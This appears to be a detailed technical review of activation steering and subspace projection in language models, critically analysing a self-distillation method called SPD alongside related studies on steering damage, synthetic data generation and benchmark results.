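In the earlier example with three-dimensional keys, keeping one direction sets the second and third numbers to zero. Suppose the current token has the query (1, 1, 0) and can attend to two tokens with the keys (0.5, 4, 1) and (2, 0, 0). Their scores are 4.5 and 2. The projection changes the first key to (0.5, 0, 0) and leaves the second unchanged, so the scores become 0.5 and 2. If we ignore the usual division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the first token's attention weight falls from about 92 to 18 per cent, and the head now reads mostly from the second token.

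Because $P$ is symmetric, $q \cdot (kP) = (qP) \cdot k$, so projecting the keys has the same effect on attention as projecting the query. In the example, the projection removed the second axis, which the query relied on. With $r = 2$, the scores would stay at 4.5 and 2, since the query has no component along the third axis.

Projecting keys can also spread attention more evenly across tokens. Projecting them onto a randomly chosen half of the directions would halve each score on average, which is like doubling the temperature of the attention softmax. In the example, halving both scores would reduce the first token's weight from 92 to 78 per cent. SPD should flatten attention less than a random projection does, because it selects key directions in which relevant queries point.

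Projecting the values leaves the attention weights at that layer alone and changes what the head retrieves. Since mixing is linear, projecting every value is the same as projecting the finished mixture:

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,(v_j P_V) = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) P_V$$

Suppose the two tokens have values (1, 0, 3) and (0, 2, 0), and $P_V$ also keeps only the first axis. With the original attention weights, the head retrieves about (0.92, 0.15, 2.77), which the value projection reduces to (0.92, 0, 0). With both projections, it retrieves only (0.18, 0, 0), because the head attends mostly to the wrong token and the value projection erases that token's content.

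Values may be more fragile than keys. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related edit to Llama-3.1-8B that replaces the keys or values of half the heads with linear estimates from the other heads. Estimating keys lowered accuracy in mathematics by only 1.97 percentage points. Even when the estimates came from psychology texts, the model kept about 92 per cent of its original accuracy, but the same treatment of values did far more damage. This is only indirect evidence about SPD, because estimating a vector is different from projecting it.

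Edits at the two hooked layers also have different effects. An edit at the middle layer changes the residual stream that all later layers read, and therefore the keys and values they compute from it. An edit at the last layer can only change the next-token prediction, because no attention block follows.

Hao and colleagues give one example of a hook that makes the model misread a problem. The problem asks how far each of two trains went after traveling 80 miles west one day and 150 miles north the next. The unaltered model answers 230 miles. When the hook uses a subspace from code examples, the model assigns 2 × 80 miles to the first train and 150 to the second, for a total of 310. Hao and colleagues conclude that the projection removed information needed to represent the problem. This fits the attention example, but they did not measure attention weights, and a single sampled answer could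 also be wrong by chance.

### Unstated details of the hook

The formulas for SPD leave several choices open. The first is whether Hao and colleagues project the keys before or after the model rotates them according to their position. For example, projecting the key (1, 0) onto the first axis after the rotation keeps the whole key at a position where the angle is zero, but erases it where the angle is 90 degrees. Projecting before the rotation keeps the whole key at every position.

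They also don't specify whether each head has its own projection or one matrix projects the keys of all heads together. A joint matrix can move part of one head's key into another's. Their cost estimate refers to a single square matrix for the hook, which may mean the projection is joint but isn't conclusive.

A third open question is whether the hook also projects the activations of the prompt tokens. If it does, the model's representation of the question is projected too. If it doesn't, attention compares each query with keys from the prompt's unprojected activations and keys from the answer's projected activations.

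### A constant shift and a varying one

Projection and steering look like opposites, but part of every projection is an addition. Keeping a subspace means subtracting everything outside it:

$$hP = h - h(I - P)$$

Let $\mu$ be the mean activation over many tokens. The subtracted part then splits in two:

$$h(I - P) = \underbrace{\mu(I - P)}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{(h - \mu)(I - P)}_{\text{varies with the input}}$$

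The first term is the same for every token, so subtracting it is equivalent to adding a steering vector $-\mu(I-P)$ with strength 1. This is an inference from the algebra. Hao and colleagues don't describe their method this way or report how large the first term is.

For values, the equivalence is exact within the attention step. Attention weights sum to one, so subtracting a vector $c$ from every value subtracts exactly $c$ from the head's output, wherever the head attends. In the example above, the removed parts of the two values are (0, 0, 3) and (0, 2, 0), with a mean of (0, 1, 1.5). The matrix $W_O$ maps this constant to a fixed vector, so the hook in effect subtracts that vector from the residual stream at every token.

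Removing the constant part from the keys normally has no effect on attention. Subtracting $c$ from every key lowers all of a query's scores by the same amount, $q \cdot c$, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, as Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) show in *Don't Lose Focus*. In the example, the removed parts of the two keys are (0, 4, 1) and (0, 0, 0), with mean (0, 2, 0.5). Subtracting only this mean changes the scores from 4.5 and 2 to 2.5 and 0. The first token still gets 92 per cent of the attention, so the drop to 18 per cent comes entirely from removing the varying part.

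This cancellation depends on details that the SPD formulas don't specify. If the hook projects keys before the rotation, the model rotates the constant by a different angle at each position, so the constant no longer cancels. It also fails to cancel if the hook skips the prompt, because the constant then affects only some of the keys.

A projection can also leave the mean in place. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) uses such a version to find the smallest subspace that supports a task:

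$$h \to \mu + (h - \mu)P$$

This removes only the varying part. Running SPD with this formula for the values would show how much of its effect comes from the constant shift. This matters for side effects because a student can acquire its teacher's steering vector by training on the teacher's text, and that finding would be more relevant to SPD if the constant shift were large.

### How edits damage generation

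During training, each layer learns to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes these activations as lying close to a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A small step along a steering vector may stay near this surface, but a large one leaves it, and later layers process the result less reliably. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) attributes less fluent and more repetitive text to the same kind of drift away from normal activations, which can also build up as steering continues from token to token.

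Steering can visibly damage long texts. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) reports tests in which a model continued from its own earlier passages. A judge model rated 50 per cent of the passages as degenerate without steering, 65 per cent with a fixed steering vector and 58 per cent with an adaptive one. Prompting alone gave 44 per cent but less control over the story. Long generation therefore produced many degenerate passages even without steering, and steering added more.

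Steering can also change a text's length. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three methods for making answers more compassionate. One method increased the average answer from about 360 to 1,000 tokens at high strength, while the other two did not lengthen answers.

Standard benchmarks may miss such damage. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), strengthening a personality trait in Qwen2.5-7B made the text less coherent, and scores for knowledge and fluency did not predict by how much. Hundia and colleagues warn that a judge may mistake nonsense for the hallucination a researcher is trying to induce, so they accepted a setting only if more than 28 of 32 answers passed a fluency check.

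### Protecting attention

Luo and colleagues traced much of the damage from one kind of steering to attention. They added a vector $\lambda r$ to the queries, where $\lambda$ is the strength. This changes the difference between the scores of tokens $j$ and $m$ by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_h}}\; r \cdot (k_j - k_m)$$

so the vector redirects attention whenever it lines up with a difference between keys. In ordinary prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80 per cent of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention from these focus tokens to the many less important ones. In one test, a model steered towards seeking power claimed that the cost of a pizza was "not provided", although the question gave it as 15 dollars.

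The steering vector $r$ must redirect some attention to have an effect, so removing every direction in which keys vary much would also remove most of the steering. The method of Luo and colleagues, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), instead removes the main directions of difference between focus tokens and other tokens, which it finds from 4,000 ordinary examples. It does so only in the 20 per cent of heads where the vector disturbs attention most.

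The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first column shows the intended effect on truthfulness. The others show general ability, averaged over four steering targets.

| Method | TruthfulQA | IFBench (instructions) | ARC (science) | HellaSwag (common sense) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Ordinary query steering | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
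| SKOP | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the gain in truthfulness and avoided most of the loss in other abilities. The comparison somewhat disadvantages ordinary steering, because Luo and colleagues chose the strength that steered best without regard to those abilities. But a shorter vector doesn't explain SKOP's advantage. At a fixed strength, when they shortened the ordinary vector in the same heads to match SKOP's, the average score on HellaSwag and GSM8K was 36.4, compared with 62.6 for SKOP.

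The experiments also varied the examples used to find the harmful directions. The average ability score across the four benchmarks was 59.6 without steering and 26.6 with ordinary steering.

| Calibration examples for SKOP | TruthfulQA | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 65.9 | 55.5 |
| Instructions only | 63.8 | 52.4 |
| Mathematics only | 64.2 | 51.1 |
| Reasoning only | 64.5 | 47.8 |
| Reading only | 63.1 | 42.7 |

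Every set recovered a large part of the lost ability, including on tasks unlike the calibration examples, so the key directions that guide attention seem to be partly shared between fields. If the same is true of SPD, a subspace extracted from mathematics problems may preserve much of the model's general-purpose computation as well as its arithmetic. The choice of examples still matters, as the 13-point gap between the mixed and reading-only sets shows.

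SKOP and SPD use projections for opposite purposes. SKOP removes a few directions from an added vector and leaves the keys intact so that the vector disturbs attention less. SPD removes half of the directions from the keys, and its procedure doesn't limit how much attention changes.

### Preserving length and adjusting strength

Another way to limit damage is to control the length, or norm, of the activation. Adding (2, 0) to the arrow (3, 4) increases its length from 5 to 6.4, while rotating it by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), which still has length 5. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, rotate activations within a plane spanned by two perpendicular unit vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$, the first of which points along the steering direction. With $B = [b_1\; b_2]$ and an activation written as a column, the edit is

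$$h \to \big(I - BB^\top + B R_\theta B^\top\big)\,h$$

The term $I - BB^\top$ keeps the part of the activation outside the plane, and $R_\theta$ rotates the part inside it by $\theta$. Both parts keep their lengths, so the activation's length stays the same. Dang and Ngo apply the rotation only at layers where the average activations of the two classes point in opposite directions along $b_1$.

The new rotation method was tested on eight models at angles all around the circle, in steps of 10 degrees. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, never exceeded the threshold set for unstable generation. Two earlier rotation methods often exceeded it, especially with the smallest models. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity, but on a compression test that detects repetition, the new method ranked in the top two for all eight models. The models also kept about 100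 per cent of their original scores on standard benchmarks. Since the new method changes both the rotation and the choice of layers, these results don't show that preserving the activations' length was the main cause.

Strictly preserving length may not be the best rule. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that allowing a modest increase in length often preserved fluency better for the same change in direction. Projection, by contrast, can only shorten keys and values. Shorter keys tend to make attention more even, and shorter values reduce what the attention block adds to the residual stream.

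Steering can also do harm where nothing needs to change. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026), vectors meant to steer a model away from bananas also disrupted a story about an old man in a forest, which continued as a remark about programming. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore adjust the strength for each token:

$$h \to \big(1 - g(h)\big)\,h + g(h)\,T(h)$$

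Here $T(h)$ is the steered activation, and $g(h)$ is a small classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much the activation resembles the unwanted behaviour. With this adjustment, the story continued normally.

They also used it to reduce toxic language in Qwen2.5-7B, choosing steering strengths to limit the loss of other abilities. An ordinary steering vector lowered the toxicity score from 29.4 to 14.2 per cent, and the adjusted version lowered it to 9.8 per cent. With either vector, the model scored about 73 per cent on MMLU, compared with 74.2 per cent without steering.

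SPD's projection also depends on the input, because it leaves activations already in the subspace unchanged. But SPD has no classifier to decide whether a token needs the edit. Replacing $T(h)$ with $hP$ in the formula would give a partial projection whose strength could vary from token to token. Hao and colleagues report only full projections.

### Runtime cost

The hook adds little running time. Hao and colleagues measured 4,200 seconds for Plain Self-Retraining with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, of which generation took 3,186 and fine-tuning 1,014. SPD took 24 seconds (0.57 per cent) longer. About 20 of those seconds came from the projections during generation and the rest from extracting the subspace.

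A developer may be able to avoid even the 20 seconds by multiplying $W_V$, the matrix that computes the values, by $P_V$ once before generation and using the result in a temporary copy of the model. This gives the same values because $(xW_V)P_V = x(W_V P_V)$, where $x$ is the input to the attention block. The same method works for keys if the projection comes before the rotation for position.

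## How steering changes the text a model writes

A projection or steering vector can make a model's text more accurate, keep it closer to the question, or merely change its layout. Hao and colleagues argue that projected text is better training material because it shows more of the skill and less of everything else. Their evidence from before fine-tuning is benchmark scores and a small set of sample outputs.

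### Scores with the projection switched on

The table compares three ways of generating text with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct: normal generation, SSD's temperature and truncation settings, and SPD's projection.

| Benchmark | Normal | SSD sampling | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (%) | 11.0 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| SVAMP (%) | 16.0 | 14.0 | 14.7 |
| MBPP (%) | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.3 |
| MMLU (%) | 46.0 | 46.5 | 47.0 |
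| BBH (%) | 32.7 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| CodeAlpaca (loss, lower is better) | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.705 |

The table appears to show how well the hooked model answers test questions, because the scores for normal generation are identical to the untrained model's benchmark results. Hao and colleagues present these numbers as the quality of the self-generated data, but the table doesn't show how many of the 7,473 mathematics solutions in the training set are correct, which would be easy to check against GSM8K's reference answers. If the hooked model were as accurate on the training prompts as on the test, more than 6,000 of those solutions would be wrong.

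The gain on GSM8K is about seven questions out of 100, or 1.5 standard errors if the two scores are independent. The other changes in accuracy are smaller relative to their standard errors. Scores fell slightly on MBPP and on SVAMP, which also tests arithmetic. Hao and colleagues report a clear improvement on MBPP, but only over SSD sampling, and it is about three problems out of 257. The CodeAlpaca loss got worse, though it is a poor guide to the programs the model writes.

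A higher GSM8K score doesn't necessarily mean better arithmetic either. The scoring program has to pick one number from each response, and Hao and colleagues don't state how it chooses. If it takes the last number, a model that solves the problem and then makes up another problem gets no credit. Something like this may explain why Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before any training, scored 30 per cent on GSM8K but only 18 per cent on SVAMP, which has simpler problems.

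### What the samples contain

Five of the published samples are programs or calculations that a reader can check by hand.

| Task | Normal output | Projected output |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first and last occurrence of a letter | wrong, with a long and misleading explanation | right, with no explanation |
| Compute a volume from three lengths | wrong | right, in one line |
| Detect lowercase letters joined by an underscore | wrong | wrong |
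| Daily income from a farmer's eggs | wrong (49 dollars) | right (18 dollars) |
| Distance a runner sprints in a week | right (540 metres), then a new problem about bacteria | wrong (180 metres) |

In the volume task, the expected results are 240, 6 and 1 for three sets of lengths. The program the model writes with projected activations multiplies the lengths and halves the product, which gives all three expected results. The program it writes without projection uses a more elaborate formula and returns a negative volume for the first set.

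The projected program for the underscore task is short, but it can never return "true" because it requires a text to contain a lowercase letter and be entirely uppercase. It also doesn't check for an underscore. The normal program does, but it crashes on a simple input such as "abc".

On the runner problem, the projected solution is tidier than the normal one but less accurate. It describes the right method, which is to multiply metres per sprint, sprints per day and days per week, and lists the quantities on separate lines. But it leaves out the last multiplication and ends with "Final answer: 180 meters." The normal solution solves the problem correctly but ends with 400, the answer to the invented bacteria problem. A scoring program that reads the last number would mark both as wrong.

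In the multiple-choice samples, the model mostly writes new questions. After a question about lymph drainage from the tip of the tongue, the normal model wrote one about the parotid gland, a salivary gland. The hooked model wrote the letter C and then another question about the tongue. After a statistics question, both versions wrote a new question without answering it. The hooked model's question, about why a certain test fails when there are too few successes or failures, was closer to the original. Such text would give a student model relevant material but few examples of how to answer a question.

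Hao and colleagues chose these samples as illustrations, so three correct answers against one is not an estimate of accuracy. They acknowledge that the projection doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and in their example of the two trains, projecting onto a code subspace made a correct solution wrong.

### Correctness, focus and format

The samples support the claim about focus better than the claim about skill. Most of the projected programs and solutions are shorter or better organised than the normal ones, and both mathematics samples end with a stated answer. But Hao and colleagues give no statistics for the whole training set, such as the average length, the share of solutions that run on into a new problem, or the share of programs that pass their tests.

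A neatly formatted program can also be incorrect. In another of the paper's examples, SSD sampling produced a function with neat comments and assertions, but the logic was wrong and the assertions were misleading.

To help separate these changes, a researcher could cut each solution generated without projection after its first complete answer and score it again. If the shortened solutions did as well as the projected ones, the projection would mainly have changed where the model stops, whereas a remaining advantage for the projected solutions would be evidence of better reasoning. For code, the researcher could make the same comparison by running the programs and ignoring the text around them.

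### Steered examples for safety classifiers

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, used steering to generate examples of bad behaviour, then tested the text by training separate safety classifiers on it. Such examples are scarce because developers train models to avoid the behaviour. The study covered hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts), toxic language, and answers that a supplied document doesn't support.

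Deshpande and colleagues extracted steering vectors from 128 pairs of good and bad examples using four methods, including the difference of class means and a simple linear classifier. They added the vectors at every layer of two open models, OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-32B. The prompts asked for ordinary, helpful answers, so any bad behaviour had to come from the steering.

The steered models answered 100 prompts at ten steering strengths, in up to 256 tokens per answer. A judge model rated how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour, and a reward model rated its coherence. Diversity across a set of answers was measured by how much the set shrank under file compression, since repetitive text shrinks more. Stronger steering generally produced more of the target behaviour and less coherence. Diversity across answers also fell with strength in seven of the eight combinations of behaviour and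 model, with correlations as low as −0.93. Variety within single answers fell less. The smaller model gave the better balance of success, coherence and diversity in most comparisons.

The classifier test used only the 7B model. The researchers replaced all the bad examples in a training set with steered ones, kept the original good examples, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B to tell the two apart. They then tested the classifier on real, unsteered text. The score in the table is AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random bad example above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance. The prompting baseline used instructions to misbehave that the researchers had improved over four to six rounds.

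| Behaviour | Original examples | Prompted examples | Best steered examples | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unsupported answers | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxic language | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

Steering therefore clearly beat prompting for two behaviours but never matched the original examples. The "best" column makes steering look better than it is, because it compares the highest test score from 28 steering runs with the score from a single prompting run. In a further experiment on unsupported answers, steering at one layer beat prompting in 12 of 24 runs, bringing the total to 41 of 136.

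Steering too strongly could ruin the training data. With an ordinary difference-of-means vector for hallucination, the classifier scored 0.988 at strength 0.4 but 0.645 at strength 1.0. At high strength, the steered answers may have differed so much from real hallucinations that the classifier learned to recognise the damage from steering instead. The classifier could also learn to rely on answer length, since stronger steering mostly shortened the 7B model's answers and lengthened the 32B model's.

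Deshpande and colleagues then looked for a measure that predicts which data will be useful. For all four behaviours, more of the target behaviour correlated with a worse classifier, with correlations from −0.41 to −0.79. They recommend the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, which is low when any of the three is low. For example, values of 1, 1 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.25.

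The harmonic mean of success and coherence had correlations with AUROC between −0.05 and 0.38. Adding diversity, measured by repeated four-word phrases, raised the correlations to between 0.27 and 0.43, which was more consistent but still modest. Coherence alone predicted AUROC much better for three behaviours, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.88, but its correlation for sycophancy was −0.69. The study gives no correlation for diversity alone.

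### Text for low-resource languages

Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, used steering to generate text in languages for which training data is often scarce. They generated reviews and encyclopedia-style sentences in 11 languages, from German to Amharic and Sundanese. They then trained a small classifier on this text to recognise sentiment or topic, and tested it on human-written text.

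Researchers compared two kinds of steering vector. The language vector is the average activation for text in one language minus the average for the other ten. The quality vector is the average for human-written text minus the average for a degraded copy, made by machine-translating the text into English, Chinese, English again and finally the original language. They scaled both vectors to length one and added them at one of three depths in four models.

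The table shows the average gain in F1, a classification score from 0 to 100, from steering at the earliest of the three depths. Each column compares the same prompt with and without steering.

| Model | Language vector, plain prompt | Quality vector, plain prompt | Language vector, five examples in prompt | Quality vector, five examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.1 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
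| Gemma-2-27B | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

With a plain prompt, the quality vector helped in 43 of 44 combinations of model and language. The gains varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B gained 13.1 points in Amharic, where it did poorly without steering, and 0.8 in Sundanese. For topic classification, putting five examples in the prompt without steering helped more, raising the average by 6 to 11 points. For sentiment, it lowered the average slightly.

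These results depend on choosing the steering strength well. Cegin and colleagues tried four strengths for each combination and picked one using validation data, whereas normal generation has no strength to choose. When they used a single strength for each model, layer and type of vector, the quality vector's success rate at the early layer fell from 98 to 80 per cent.

The names of the vectors may also be misleading. In both Llama models, the language and quality vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions for Slovak and most other languages. Yet for Slovak text from Llama-3.1-8B, the language vector raised F1 by 4.0 points and the quality vector by 4.3. Since nearly opposite vectors produced similar gains, some of the benefit may come from disturbing the model in any direction, perhaps because this makes its text more varied. Adding random vectors of the same length would test this, but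 the study compares steering only with no steering.

Steered text could be more useful for training even when a judge model rated it lower. With a plain prompt, steering with the language vector at an early layer of Llama-3.1-70B reduced judged fluency by 10.6 per cent and agreement with the intended label by 8.3 per cent, but the classifier trained on the text improved by 2.6 points.

### Strength, fluency and diversity

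The two studies' findings on diversity seem to conflict. Deshpande and colleagues found that diversity usually falls as steering gets stronger, while Cegin and colleagues found that steering often raises it. With five examples in the prompt, the early quality vector increased the share of distinct three-character sequences in all four models, by 1.4 to 14 per cent.

A theoretical result can explain part of the difference. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model in which steering changes the probability of a next token $z$ from $p_0(z)$ to

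$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $M(z)$ measures how much more likely token $z$ is in contexts that express the target concept than in contrasting contexts. As $\alpha$ increases, a token's probability rises as long as its $M(z)$ is above the current probability-weighted average. Stronger steering raises this average, so most tokens first gain and then lose probability, while only those with the highest $M(z)$ keep gaining.

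Suppose three tokens have $M$ values of 0, 1 and 2, and initial probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 per cent.

| Strength | Token with $M=0$ | Token with $M=1$ | Token with $M=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| 2 | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 8% | 91% |

At strength 1, the model chooses more evenly among tokens than it does without steering, so its text would be more varied. At strength 4, it picks the same token nine times out of ten. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that a useful range of strengths exists before this collapse, and their tests on 11 language models supported the theory. The best strength also depends on the prompt.

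The designs of the two studies also matter. Deshpande and colleagues used a different prompt for each answer and steered every answer towards the same behaviour, which would tend to make the answers more alike. Cegin and colleagues used the same prompt for every text with a given label and language, so the outputs were probably similar even without steering. Their steering vectors were also unrelated to the labels.

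*From Stories to Features* (2026), a study of concept vectors, found that stronger steering made text express the concept more but also made it less fluent and less relevant to the instruction. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found the same trade-off when they steered models towards 60 everyday concepts. Much of the lost fluency came from repetition. Steering was also far less effective on instruction-tuned models than on their base versions.

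The choice of measurement can hide this damage. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* measures how probable the steered text is under the unsteered model. Like perplexity, this measure can favour repetitive text. Macocco and colleagues found that the number of different words divided by the total agreed better with judged fluency.

Judge models are also imperfect measures of fluency. Macocco and colleagues found that human raters and the judge agreed reasonably well on fluency, with a kappa of 0.62 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But Xenos and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.19 between human and judge ratings of fluency for individual texts. They attribute this to the judge using the scale differently.

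### How far "capability" describes the change

Steering can change a text's subject, tone, language, length and variety. The two studies of synthetic data show that such changes can be useful, but neither required the model to become more skilled. A steered hallucination is a good training example because it is false, and a review in Slovak only has to read like a review and express the right sentiment.

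Arithmetic and programming are different, because the answer has to be right. The higher GSM8K score could come from better reasoning, or from a model that states its answer clearly and then stops. The second explanation is plausible for mathematics because the calibration loss SPD uses to extract its subspace covers only the final number, so the projection may favour directions that help the model state a result. Code fits this explanation less well, because the loss there covers test assertions, yet programs generated with the projection contain fewer test lines than those generated without it.

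A prompt may produce the same change. Macocco and colleagues found that prompting was better than steering at adding a concept to a text but worse at removing toxic language. The corresponding test for SPD would be to ask the unaltered model for a short solution that ends with a final answer. Hao and colleagues don't report that comparison, so it is unclear whether the projection selects a capability or a way of presenting answers.

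## How much training on projected text improves the model, and why

Hao and colleagues have the hooked model write one completion for each training prompt, which gives 7,473 mathematics solutions, 464 programs and 2,000 multiple-choice answers. They don't filter this text. They then switch off the hooks and fine-tune the original model on one of these sets for five epochs, or passes through the data. The fine-tuned model learns only from the text, and they test it without hooks.

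The fine-tuning adds LoRA corrections of rank 8 to the attention matrices that compute queries, keys, values and outputs. If $z$ is a prompt and its completion joined together, the loss for one example is

$$-\sum_{t=2}^{|z|} \log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

As written, the loss sums from the second token of the prompt, so the student also learns to predict the human-written questions. If Plain Self-Retraining (PSR) uses the same loss, this affects SPD and PSR equally. But a comparison between SPD and the untrained model would include any benefit from training on those questions.

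### Results for six models

For each test, the table gives the scores of the untrained model, PSR and SPD in per cent. The first five rows come from the first version of the paper. The last row comes from a later version and is an average over three random seeds.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11 / 17 / 22 | 16 / 19 / 32 | 46 / 43 / 49 | 32.7 / 33.7 / 38.7 |
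| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49 / 47 / 50 | 72 / 69 / 80 | 65 / 72 / 68.5 | 47.3 / 48.3 / 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 57 / 55 / 58 | 77 / 82 / 84 | 72.5 / 72.5 / 74 | 54 / 55.3 / 54.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 30 / 29 / 33 | 18 / 12 / 19 | 63 / 61 / 65.5 | 49 / 48.7 / 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39 / 26 / 40 | 57 / 52 / 56.7 | 60 / 62 / 62.5 | 59 / 56.7 / 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47 / 49 / 51 | 83 / 72 / 87 | 61 / 66.5 / 69 | 52.2 / 54.7 / 59.7 |

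SPD beat the untrained model in 22 of these 24 comparisons, all except Llama's scores on SVAMP and BBH. It also beat PSR in 22, losing on MMLU with the 7B model and on BBH with the 14B model.

Most of the gains are small, however. The five larger models gained an average of 2.0 points on GSM8K, 3.9 on SVAMP, 3.6 on MMLU and 2.0 on BBH. On GSM8K, they each answered one to four more questions correctly out of 100, compared with 11 more for the 0.5B model.

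Programming improved more consistently. The 7B model's MBPP score rose from 59.9 to 68.5 per cent and Llama's from 29.6 to 37.7 per cent, while the 14B model gained only 1.6 points. PSR scored slightly higher than SPD with Llama (38.0 against 37.7 per cent), and in the first version it also scored higher with the 0.5B model (29.0 against 25.5 per cent). SPD gave the lowest CodeAlpaca loss with all six models, but PSR often came close. With the 7B model, the loss fell from 0.653 to 0.603 with PSR and 0.597 with SPD.

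PSR trains a model on its own unaltered text, which should leave its scores roughly the same, apart from random variation. Yet the 7B model fell from 59.9 to 38.9 per cent on MBPP, a drop of almost five standard errors, and Llama lost 13 points on GSM8K and gained 8.4 on MBPP. Something in the pipeline besides the projection therefore has a large effect on scores. It could be the sampling settings, a length limit that cuts off completions, or the way training marks the end of an answer. SPD's 30-point lead over PSR on MBPP with the 7B model comes mostly from PSR's 21-point drop.

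Simple Self-Distillation (SSD) also did much worse in the experiments of Hao and colleagues than in those of Zhang and colleagues, where it improved all six models at programming. Here it lowered MBPP scores for the 7B, 14B and Llama models, and cut the 7B model's GSM8K score from 49 to 28 per cent. Hao and colleagues trained on 464 programs, compared with about 10,000 in the original work. SSD also depends heavily on its temperature and truncation settings, so these results don't show that SPD would beat a well-tuned version of it.

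### Where the largest gains come from

The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 16.3 per cent over untrained models, 13 per cent over other self-distillation methods and 15.7 per cent outside the calibration field. These are percentage points, and all three match results for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the smallest model:

| Reported gain | Benchmark | SPD score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
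| 16.3 | SVAMP | 32.3 | untrained model, 16.0 |
| 13.0 | SVAMP | 32.3 | PSR, 19.3 |
| 15.7 | GSM8K | 26.7, using a subspace from multiple-choice questions | untrained model, 11.0 |

The first two gains are based on the same SPD score, and each test has 100 questions. Among the other five models, the largest gain over the untrained model is 8.6 points, for the 7B model on MBPP. "Up to" is accurate, but a developer who tries SPD on a larger model should expect a gain of a few points.

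### Splitting the gain into parts

On the 0.5B model, Hao and colleagues also tested other subspaces with the same number of directions. The table gives the students' scores in per cent, with standard deviations where reported.

| Training text | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 11.0 ± 0.0 | 16.0 ± 0.0 |
| Unaltered output (PSR) | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| Projected onto top directions from shuffled labels | 15.0 ± 2.5 | 20.0 ± 2.1 |
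| Projected onto the complement of the top directions | 16.0 ± 0.9 | 24.0 ± 1.2 |
| Projected onto the bottom directions | 17.0 ± 0.9 | 25.0 ± 1.2 |
| Projected onto the top directions (SPD) | 23.0 ± 2.6 | 32.3 ± 1.2 |

PSR, which uses no projection, accounts for 6.0 of the 12 points gained on GSM8K and 3.3 of the 16.3 gained on SVAMP. Projecting onto the bottom directions, to which the calibration loss is least sensitive, adds nothing on GSM8K but 5.7 points on SVAMP. Switching from the bottom to the top directions adds a further 6.0 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on SVAMP. By this count, about half of the gain on each test depends on choosing the right directions.

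The bottom directions are a useful control because the hook still deletes half of the directions but keeps the wrong half. If any projection of this rank worked equally well, the bottom and top directions would give similar scores. But the two halves may differ in more than their relevance to the task. If the top directions also account for most of the length of ordinary keys and values, projecting onto them changes the model less, and the student may do better because its training text is less damaged. Hao and colleagues could check this by measuring how much of each activation remains after each projection.

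At the default rank, the bottom directions and the complement should be the same subspace. A full singular value decomposition of gradients with 128 entries gives 128 perpendicular directions. If the top 64 form the columns of $V_{\text{top}}$ and the other 64 those of $V_{\text{bottom}}$, then

$$V_{\text{bottom}} V_{\text{bottom}}^\top = I - V_{\text{top}} V_{\text{top}}^\top$$

The right-hand side is the projection onto the complement, but the two rows in the table differ by one point on each test. This difference is noise unless the implementation treats the two differently in an undocumented way.

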